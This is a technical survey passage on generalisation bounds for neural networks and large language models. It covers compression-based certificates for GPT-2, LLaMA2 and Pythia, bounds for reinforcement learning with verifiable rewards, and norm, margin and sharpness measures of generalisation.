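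Tokens are not independent draws either, since each depends on those before it. Whole documents are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. If there are ten million documents and the loss ranges over 19 bits, a penalty of two bits per token allows a model file of about 40 kilobytes. GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, takes up 62 megabytes even at four bits per weight.

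### Documents as independent examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first bounds for language models that beat guessing. To limit the loss they use *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's prediction with an even guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p_smoothed = (1 − α) · p_model + α / V

No token can now have a probability below α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the maximum loss is 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. With α = 0.5, the maximum falls to 16.6 bits, but smoothing can add up to one bit per token. The best α lies in between and can be chosen after training, because specifying one of eight candidates adds only three bits to the model's description.

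Each document counts as one example, and its loss is the average loss over its tokens. The bound is the countable-hypothesis bound with its penalty multiplied by Δ, the width of the interval in which the smoothed loss lies. The compressed size of a model h again determines its prior weight P(h). The bound applies to the smoothed model, which differs slightly from the trained model.

Lotfi and colleagues measure the training loss on a random sample of 10,000 documents, which takes 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Computing it on all the documents would take three days on eight. The sampling error adds another Hoeffding term to the bound, about 0.2 bits at 95% confidence. This term does not depend on the size of the model, because the sample is drawn after training.

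The hard part is compressing the network. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which engineers developed to fine-tune models with less computation, leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 4 has 6,144. Lotfi and colleagues' method, SubLoRA, trains a network from random starting weights by combining LoRA with the random subspaces from the image experiments. A fixed random matrix generates all the entries of the thin matrices from a shorter list of 5,000 to 200,000 adjustable numbers. Training then rounds each number to one of 11 or 17 levels. At 17 levels, a list of 50,000 numbers takes up at most 26 kilobytes.

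The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about nine billion tokens. Top-k error is the share of tokens that are not among the model's k most probable guesses.

| Training method | Bound on loss (bits) | Loss on held-out text (bits) | Bound on top-1 error | Bound on top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% | 58.34% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% | 67.26% |
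| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% | 75.95% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% | 99.80% |

The SubLoRA bound is only 1.6 bits above the measured loss, but the model it covers predicts text poorly. A loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to choosing among about 1,480 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.35 bits to choosing among about 20. The SubLoRA model often writes ungrammatical text. As with the ImageNet certificate, the guarantee applies to a substitute model that is not good enough for practical use.

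The bounds reflect some of the structure of language. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on top-1 error became vacuous.

They also conclude that larger models have better bounds, and that this disproves the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data. Their evidence is weak. Across five models from 124 million to 849 million parameters, the bounds on loss ranged only from 11.95 to 12.12 bits. The smallest model had the worst loss bound, even though it had the most thorough search for good settings. But the bounds on top-1 error show no trend with size, and those on top-100 error get slightly worse as models grow.

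### Tokens as examples

A dataset contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound based on the number of tokens could allow much larger compressed model files. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound without assuming that tokens are independent.

Imagine that the text appears one token at a time. Before each token appears, a given model has an expected loss on it, where the expectation is over all the ways the text could continue from that point. The actual loss is sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but given everything that came before, the average difference is zero. A sequence of differences with this property is called a *martingale difference sequence*. Azuma's inequality limits the average of such a sequence in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of independent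 errors. For m tokens it gives

average over i of E[ −log₂ p(Xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ] ≤ training loss + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The left-hand side differs from ordinary true error because the contexts x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are fixed to those in the training text, and only the next token Xᵢ is drawn afresh. For example, if the training text contains "She opened the door and", the bound concerns how well the model would predict a new next token after exactly those words, drawn from the same source. It does not cover contexts absent from the training text.

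A table that stored the training text would predict fresh continuations badly wherever several are plausible. Memorising is enough where the context determines the next token, as near the end of a famous quotation, because the fresh draw repeats the original. Lotfi and colleagues estimated how common each case is by sampling continuations from Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B, and found that many contexts allowed a wide range of next tokens, especially at the start of a sentence. A non-vacuous bound of this kind therefore requires some generalisation, though less than a bound on new documents would.

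With nine billion examples, extreme compression makes the bound worse. SubLoRA gives a token-level bound of 10.49 bits for GPT-2 Small. Monarch matrices, which replace each weight matrix with two sparse factors and a reordering between them, give 7.65 bits. Ordinary GPT-2 Small, trained as usual and compressed only by quantisation (rounding the finished weights to a few levels), gives a slightly better bound of 7.61 bits.

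For LLaMA2, Lotfi and colleagues used public versions quantised to about two bits per weight and computed the bounds on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Model | Dataset | Bound on loss (bits) | Bound on top-1 error | Bound on top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.82% | 26.98% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 79.19% | 32.72% |
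| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.50% | 44.23% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 4.28 | 47.50% | 12.56% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.51 | 47.85% | 14.44% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 58.26% | 25.04% |

Uniform guessing over LLaMA2's smaller vocabulary gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token, so all of these bounds are far from vacuous. They are the first to cover models that write fluent text. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text LLaMA2 was trained on, but the bounds hold whether or not training used the Amber text, because the penalty counts the entire stored model.

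In both families, the bound gets worse as the model gets larger, although larger models predict better. At two bits per weight, the complexity penalty on top-1 error is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter one, and this difference outweighs the larger model's lower training error. This weakens one argument for the bounds, which is that the quantity they bound correlates with accuracy on other language tasks. Lotfi and colleagues report a correlation of 97.9%, but it comes from only four GPT-2 models and uses an estimate of the quantity, whereas the computed bounds rank those models in the opposite order.

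Comparing a language model with simpler predictors shows how much of the model's ability the bounds account for. A Markov chain predicts the next token from a table of how often each token follows the previous k tokens. The best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, using one previous token, because the table became too large with longer contexts. GPT-2 Small has a better bound of 7.6 bits with a context of 1,024 tokens, but the bound is only slightly worse, at 7.9 bits, for a version limited to the four previous tokens.

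### A bound that uses the variation in the loss

Azuma's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the loss on every token swings across its full range. Finzi and colleagues prove an inequality that takes account of how much the loss really varies. The older inequalities of this type require the true variance, which depends on the unknown distribution of text. The new one uses a substitute that anybody can compute. For each token, it compares the actual loss with the average loss that would result if the next token came from the model's own predicted distribution. Their bound is

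loss of the compressed model ≤ training loss + C · ln V + Σ · √C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

The loss is now in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). C is the complexity per token, essentially the length of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Σ measures the variation in the loss, and the √(2C) term accounts for the effect of smoothing. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. When C is well below 1, replacing √C with C in the leading term is a considerable improvement.

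Finzi and colleagues apply the bound to *compute-optimal* models, whose size and amount of training text give the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Earlier work on scaling laws found that such models have about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes three bits, C is 3 · ln 2 / 20 regardless of model size, which they round to roughly 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they estimate the terms as follows.

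| Term | Estimate (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| C · ln V | 1.22 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss, Σ · √C | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

Such a model has a training loss of around 2 nats, so the bound on its true loss is about 3.8 nats. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for random guessing. With Azuma's inequality, the leading term alone would be about 2.6 nats.

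Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They chose checkpoints trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter, quantised the weights to four bits and computed the bounds at 99% confidence. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not quantise properly, and interpolated between checkpoints for the two smallest models. Both the bounds and the training loss improved with model size.

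The measured improvement in the gap is small, however. The variation Σ fell with the number of parameters N roughly as 0.27 + 8,337 · N^(−0.54), and the quantisation gap also shrank, but together these terms contribute only a fraction of a nat. The two largest terms depend only on C, and at four bits per weight they add up to about 2 nats for every model in the family.

The claim that the gap keeps shrinking therefore depends on whether larger models hold less information per training token. Finzi and colleagues give an argument for this based on *prequential coding*. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that piece in exactly the same way and go on to the next one. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and also the trained model.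 The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the cost of encoding the text with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model itself:

information in the model ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss at that point − final loss)

On a plot of loss against training tokens, this complexity is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss follows the usual scaling law, the area grows as D^0.63, where D is the number of tokens. Training on ten times as much text then increases the complexity by a factor of only 4.3, so the complexity per token falls by a factor of 2.3. The measured Pythia curves gave a similar exponent of 0.5 ± 0.1.

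This is a good reason to expect smaller gaps at larger scale, but not a proof. The calculation requires a lower bound on the length of the shortest encoding of the text given the finished model, and the model's loss provides only an upper bound. The scaling law is also empirical, and Finzi and colleagues do not explain it. For all the Pythia models, the prequential estimate gives worse bounds than counting the bits of the stored weights. If the fitted curves continue, the two would cross somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

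### Counting only the update to a pretrained model

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model to a task rather than train one from scratch. The penalty then only has to count the adjustment, as with the image networks that started from weights trained on another dataset. Lotfi and colleagues tried this on a small scale with GPT-2 and SubLoRA. On deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the bound on the error rate was 35.3% when starting from the pretrained model and a vacuous 71.7% when starting from random weights.

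Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the idea to a common method for improving the reasoning of current models. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The usual worry is that this tunes the model to its practice problems. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of new problems that the tuned model answers correctly.

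The model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a right or a wrong answer. This complicates the proof, which has to cover every possible update at once, because a different update would produce different answers. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each candidate token, they draw a random number from a fixed distribution and add it to the model's score for that token, then pick the token with the highest total. This selects every token with exactly the probability the model predicted. The random numbers do not depend on the model, so they can be drawn in advance, and the answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the numbers and the update. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to both the prompts and the random numbers.

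Suppose the update takes ℓ bits to store and there are m training prompts. Accuracy is measured on m₀ of these, with n answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √( ln(3/δ) / 2m₀ ) − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (ℓ · ln 2 + 2 · ln ℓ + ln(3/δ)) / 2m )

The bound is useful only if ℓ is tiny. But the penalty depends only on the final update, not on how it was found, so the search can use a much larger update. Zhu and colleagues first train a "teacher", the base model Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter, and then a "student" with a far smaller adapter. The student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, whereas a checker gives only one result per answer. The student's adapter has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in total. Rounding these to five levels reduces the whole update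 to between 428 and 998 bytes.

The table gives the training data and update size for each domain. The last column is the total penalty from the formula at 95% confidence, with 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts.

| Domain | Training prompts | Update (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
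| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy was therefore 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so most of the improvement is guaranteed to carry over to new problems of the same kind. The student also remains usable, with 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. This loss in performance is much smaller than with SubLoRA.

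Each part of the method mattered. Training the small adapter directly, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15 points on average. An ordinary LoRA adapter on the 4-billion model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. A rank-1 adapter on a 2-billion model gave bounds slightly above guessing but below that model's accuracy before tuning.

An update of less than a kilobyte can hold very little new knowledge. It therefore seems more likely that the training makes the base model's existing abilities easier to use, although Zhu and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of new capabilities. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The Text-to-SQL task accepts a query only inside particular markers, and the base model's average training reward was 0.04, on a scale where a correct query scores 1 and a malformed one scores −1.

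According to the paper, the guarantee applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, and nobody has shown that the necessary compression works for models much larger than 4 billion parameters. A simpler alternative is to keep some prompts out of training. With 4,096 of these prompts and 64 answers to each, the paper's own theory gives a penalty of 2.4 points for any model, including the more accurate teacher. The description-length bound is therefore useful mainly when every prompt is needed for training, or for explaining why the tuned model generalises.

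### Prompts that were already in the pretraining data

The penalty can leave out the base model only if that model does not depend on the training prompts. It is uncertain whether Qwen3.5 meets this condition, because the datasets are public and some are years older than the model, which came out in February 2026. The datasets include the test questions of well-known benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues do not address whether Qwen's pretraining data contained any of them.

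If it did, the formal guarantee does not hold, for the same reason that choosing a prior after seeing the data invalidates a bound. The size of the problem depends on how much the model memorised. Suppose a fifth of the prompts were in the pretraining data with their answers, and the tuned model gets 95% of these right but only 50% of new ones. Its measured accuracy is then 59%, which is 9 points too high. That exceeds the whole penalty in three of the four domains, so the "guaranteed" accuracy could be higher than the true one. A low score before tuning does not rule this out, because tuning could teach the model how to format answers it had already memorised.

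Counting the base model in the penalty would make the bound valid, as it does for LLaMA2, but too loose to be useful. With 456,285 prompts and 64 answers to each, four billion weights at two bits each give a penalty of about 88, or 8,800 percentage points. The LLaMA2 bound avoids this only because it is computed over 1.2 trillion tokens. A practical solution is to use prompts that were written after the base model was finished and not derived from older ones.

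### Counting active features instead of weights

Compression usually changes the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, try to avoid this by measuring the complexity of the model's internal activity. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that represents the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They define the model's complexity as P · ln(em/P), where m is the number of features in the dictionary and P is the number that are ever active on a sample of text. This is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features out of m.

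With 70,000 test sequences of 32 tokens, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but they do not support the idea that a small number of active features explains generalisation.

For GPT-2 Small, 24,399 of the 24,576 features were active, so hardly any selection took place. The formula is also very loose in this range. It gives about 24,600 for the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the active features, but the correct value is about 1,050, because choosing 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing 177 to leave out. With the correct count, the complexity penalty would fall from 7.0 bits to 1.4. The measure also doesn't distinguish language from noise. On random tokens, slightly fewer features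 were active than on English text, and the penalty was almost identical. The total bound was higher on noise mainly because the model's loss was higher.

The comparison between the two models has a similar flaw. Gemma-2B has a lower complexity penalty because its autoencoder has a smaller dictionary, with 16,384 features, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest that it is easier to certify because larger models have more compressible representations.

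Both the language model and the autoencoder were fixed before the test text was drawn, so the ordinary test-set bound applies to the smoothed language model, with a margin of about 0.08 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this bound is tighter than theirs, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises. To support that explanation, their complexity measure would need to be small for models that generalise and large for those that do not, and this has not been shown.

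### Usefulness, truthfulness and rare failures

A guarantee of low prediction loss is weak evidence that a language model is useful. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the versions without dialogue training, because that training made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. Most people would still rather use the chat version as an assistant. The bounds also concern contexts that people wrote, whereas a model in use continues its own output, so a mistake near the start of an answer can affect everything after it. Finzi and colleagues list this among the limits of their work and suggest that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant.

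A model can predict text well without being truthful. If 30% of the documents that discuss some question repeat a popular myth, the lowest possible loss comes from giving the myth a probability of 30%. A model that always gave the correct answer would have a higher loss. Social biases in the text raise the same problem, and Lotfi and colleagues warn in their document-level paper that generalisation bounds may not capture them. Compressing a model to certify it may also remove isolated facts that the original could recall. In an experiment with GPT-2 models trained on number sequences, Lotfi and colleagues found that coarser rounding destroyed memorised random sequences much sooner than sequences with a simple rule.

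The bounds for reinforcement learning are closer to being useful because they cover complete answers that the tuned model wrote. They still depend on the checker, since a program can pass its unit tests and contain a bug that the tests don't exercise.

Rare failures have almost no effect on average loss. If a model gives the correct token nearly zero probability once in a million tokens, at a smoothed loss of 19 bits, its average loss rises by 0.00002 bits, while the complexity penalty in the LLaMA2-7B bound is roughly one bit. A bound on the rate of one specific failure would be more informative, but the length of the model's description would still limit how low that bound could be. Suppose the Text-to-SQL student answered each of its 2.5 million training prompts once and never showed a certain failure. The sharper bound for functions with no training errors would then put the failure rate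 below about one in 460. The same result on 2.5 million new prompts would put it below one in 850,000.

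## Regularisation, weight norms and margins

Unlike most compression bounds, bounds based on the size of the weights apply to the network as trained. They also fit the common view that regularisation keeps the weights small, so training in effect chooses from a smaller class. This view is right for linear classifiers but only partly right for deep networks.

### Common ways to regularise

Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖ is the *norm* of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. If training finds the minimum of this sum, the learned network has the lowest training loss of any network whose norm is no larger. The penalty therefore works like a limit on the norm, but the limit is known only after training. A generalisation bound can cover limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on by giving each a share of the failure probability. The bound's penalty for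 the learned network then depends on the network's own norm, rounded up to the next limit.

Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete, usually when performance on held-out examples stops improving. This limits how far the weights can move from their starting point. For example, a thousand steps of length at most 0.01 can move them a distance of at most 10.

Dropout and data augmentation do not limit the norm directly. Dropout stops the network from relying heavily on any one unit. Augmentation requires the network to give cropped or flipped copies of an image the same label, and fewer functions can meet that requirement. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues note in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) that augmentation also complicates the theory, because the altered copies are not independent draws. Taking ten crops from each of 50,000 photographs still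 gives only 50,000 independent examples.

### Why a small norm limits capacity

For a linear classifier, the norm can replace the number of weights in the bound. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1. If the class contains every weight vector w with norm at most B, the best match on n inputs is

max over w of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ (w · xᵢ) = (B/n) · ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖

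The sum on the right is a random walk of n steps. If no input is longer than ρ, the walk ends, on average, at most ρ√n from its start, so the complexity is at most Bρ/√n, which does not involve the number of coordinates.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with the support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The resulting boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and some vector of norm 5 meets this condition on all possible examples. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a standard bound puts the SVM's true error below 2 · 5/√10,000 plus a confidence term of 0.027, or about 12.7%. This bound does not depend on the number of input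 coordinates, whereas a VC bound is useless once there are more coordinates than examples.

However, the norm of a classifier's weights is meaningful only relative to the size of its scores. Halving all the weights halves both the norm and the scores, so the scores no longer reach 1, but the predictions stay the same.

### The spectrally normalised margin bound

In a network that sorts inputs into several classes, the *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two signals, so the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds how much the network can magnify a change in its input.

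Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined these quantities in a bound that holds for all networks and all margins γ at once. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the confidence term, it is

true error ≤ margin error + (ρ / γ√n) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The margin error is again the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, and ρ is now the typical length of an input. Layer i has spectral norm sᵢ, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of its units' incoming weight vectors. For some architectures, it is better to measure the weights from a fixed reference matrix than from zero. The number of weights appears only in the logarithmic factors.

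The product of spectral norms is the main difficulty. If a network has ten units in every layer, and the weight vectors within each layer have length 2 and are at right angles to each other, each layer has a spectral norm of 2 and a bᵢ of 20. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.5 for two layers, 16 for five and 1,450 for ten. Most of the increase comes from the product, which rises from 4 to 1,024.

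A deeper network may also have larger margins, but probably not large enough to offset the penalty. ReLU switches off about half the units, so a typical signal in this network grows by a factor of about √2 per layer, while the bound uses a factor of 2. If the margins grew at the same rate as typical signals, the penalty for ten layers would still be about 90. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks with a given product of spectral norms grows in proportion to that product, so a better proof for that class cannot remove the product from the bound.

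Dropping the product of spectral norms would make the bound false. As Nagarajan explains, multiplying the last layer's weights by a million would then raise every margin a millionfold and shrink the penalty almost to nothing, without changing the network's predictions. In the normalised bound, the product rises by the same factor and cancels the change.

Bartlett and colleagues used the formula to compare trained networks, not to calculate an error bound. They trained AlexNet on several datasets with plain SGD and no regularisation, and divided each margin by the complexity term. The raw margins on CIFAR-10 looked similar with true and random labels, but the normalised margins were clearly smaller with random labels. The normalised margins were largest on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and about as small on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Late in training, the spectral norms kept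 growing but the margins grew with them, which explained why generalisation did not get worse. Weight decay made no visible difference to the normalised margins.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one architecture. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* cites Nagarajan and Kolter's less favourable finding that some spectral-norm bounds increase with the size of the training set while measured error falls. Bartlett and colleagues also left open why SGD should find networks with large margins.

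### Gradient descent and the largest margin

*Implicit regularisation* is a soft bias that comes from the training algorithm rather than from an explicit regulariser such as a penalty. The clearest theorem about it is in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). It concerns a linear classifier with weights w, trained on data that some weight vector classifies without error. Training minimises the logistic loss, which is ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)) for an example x with label y of +1 or −1.

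This loss is never zero, but it gets closer to zero as correct scores grow, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights without limit. The theorem describes the direction in which they grow. After t steps of a suitably small fixed size, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder

where ŵ is the SVM's weight vector. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates and the classifier approaches the one with the largest margin. The starting point and the step size do not affect the limit.

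This happens because an example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially with its score. An example with a score of 5 has about 2.7 times as much influence as one of equal length with a score of 6. If the weights grow tenfold, the scores become 50 and 60 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples closest to the boundary have much influence. The weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the SVM solution.

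Together with the norm bound, this explains why an unregularised linear classifier can generalise with more weights than examples. But the classifier approaches the largest-margin direction very slowly. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the training loss falls about a thousandfold, while the distance to that direction only halves. The classifier can therefore keep improving long after its training error reaches zero.

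Soudry and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation.

| Passes over the data | Norm of the last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Larger weights make the network more confident, which raises the loss on every image it still gets wrong. Early stopping based on the validation loss would have ended training near the first row and kept a worse classifier. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error rate instead.

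### How far the theorem extends to deep networks

The proof covers a deep ReLU network only if training changes a single layer, the training loss goes to zero, and each unit eventually stops switching on or off for any training example. That layer's weights then converge in direction to the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li later proved a weaker result for networks in which all layers train together. It applies to networks where multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, which excludes those with residual connections. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but this point may not be a local maximum of the margin. The margin is measured relative to the norm of all the weights together,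 and a network can have many solutions that are equally good by this measure.

The preference also depends on the optimiser. In the linear case, Soudry and colleagues found that momentum did not change the limit, but Adam reached a different classifier that also had no training errors. For AdaGrad, a related method, the limit can depend on the starting point and the step size. Developers train many large models with Adam or similar methods, and the theorem does not describe what these methods converge to, even in the linear case.

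### Comparing measures on thousands of networks

If norms or margins explain generalisation, they should at least predict which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures this way. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations. Including repetitions and a second dataset, of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

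Jiang and colleagues trained all the networks to the same low training loss, because otherwise a measure could have scored well just by reflecting how closely each network had fitted the data. They left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often could not reach that loss.

They scored each measure with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair. They also calculated an average over comparisons in which only one setting changed. This second score matters because a measure that detected only depth would get 0.36 on the first and 0.11 on the second.

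| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The *path norm* is computed by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output, squaring each product, adding up the squares and taking the square root of the total. *Sharpness* describes how easily a change in the weights worsens the fit. The version in the table is the inverse of the largest relative change in the weights for which training error stays at or below 10%, even in the worst direction.

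The spectral bound did worst, ranking about three quarters of all pairs in the wrong order, and the correlation was negative for each of the seven settings. For depth it was −0.91, because deeper networks generalised better while the bound grew, as the product of layer norms would suggest. This is strong evidence against the spectral bound as an explanation of why these networks generalise. It does not contradict the theorem, since an upper bound can be correct for two networks and still be higher for the one that generalises better.

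The dropout results undermine the idea that regularisation works by keeping weights small. More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap, but it tended to increase the norm of the weights, their distance from their initial values and the spectral bound.

Sharpness did much better. On the second score, it even beat a ranking based on the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added. But sharpness is only one component of a bound and lacks the terms that would make it an upper limit on error. The full bounds built from it predicted less well. Jiang and colleagues also caution that they studied relatively small convolutional networks and only two image datasets.

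An average can hide cases where a measure fails completely. Dziugaite and colleagues compared 24 of these measures on pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as depth or the number of training examples, and recorded the worst result for each measure. Every measure had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction with every random seed. Some norm-based bounds grew when small networks were trained on more data. Norms did better than other measures at predicting the effect of the learning rate. This worst-case test is strict, but it is better than an average for judging a proposed explanation, because one consistent failure shows that the explanation is incomplete.

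### Large changes in the norm, small changes in error

Zhang and Louis looked for changes in training that hardly affect accuracy and checked whether the measures also stayed nearly constant. They concentrated on the path norm because many researchers regard it as the strongest norm-based measure. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves both the function and the path norm unchanged, but usually changes the ordinary norm.

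They trained ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and both rose and fell. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it began between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error barely differed between the three settings.

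The path norm's relationship to the difficulty of the data was no more consistent. As Zhang and Louis randomised more of the labels, the norm fell under SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 but rose with a learning rate of 0.1.

To quantify this instability, they took pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors were within one percentage point, and calculated the typical ratio between the two networks' values of each measure. The ratio was about 3 for the path norm. For the product of spectral norms, it was about 10²⁸ across the architectures they tested, but only about 40 for the shallowest one on CIFAR-10. The number of weights had a perfect ratio of 1 because it does not change during training, but it predicts generalisation badly, so a good measure needs more than stability.

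Their most controlled test changes the weights in a way that provably does not change the function the network computes. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In a fully normalised network, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by c. The learning rate must therefore be c² times as high for a step to change the scaled weights by the same proportion as before.

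Zhang and Louis proved that one can exploit this at every step of training. If the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes to match, the network computes exactly the same function at each step t as in an ordinary run, but its weights are α^(−t) times as large, for a constant α slightly below 1. With α = 0.9999, which typical settings allow, the weights are about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. In a normalised network trained on MNIST, this procedure raised the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed.

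Jiang and colleagues partly remedied this by folding the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure. The two runs would then have practically the same folded weights, so the inflation would disappear. Folding protects a measure against one kind of rescaling, but researchers have to find and remove each such symmetry separately.

### Whether a measure should respond to the optimiser

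Other researchers see sensitivity to the optimiser as a merit. The optimiser affects which function training produces, as comparing gradient descent with Adam on separable data shows, and researchers could not use a measure insensitive to this effect to explain why one training recipe works better than another. Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should change when the learned function changes, but they object to measures that vary widely while test error and predictions stay essentially the same.

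The rescaling test supports them fully, because rescaling doesn't change the function. The comparison between SGD and Adam is less conclusive. Two networks with 8% error can misclassify different images, so a difference in the path norm might reflect a real difference between the functions. A measure whose trend reverses with the learning rate is much harder to defend, since a researcher could draw opposite conclusions about noisy labels from two equally reasonable experiments.

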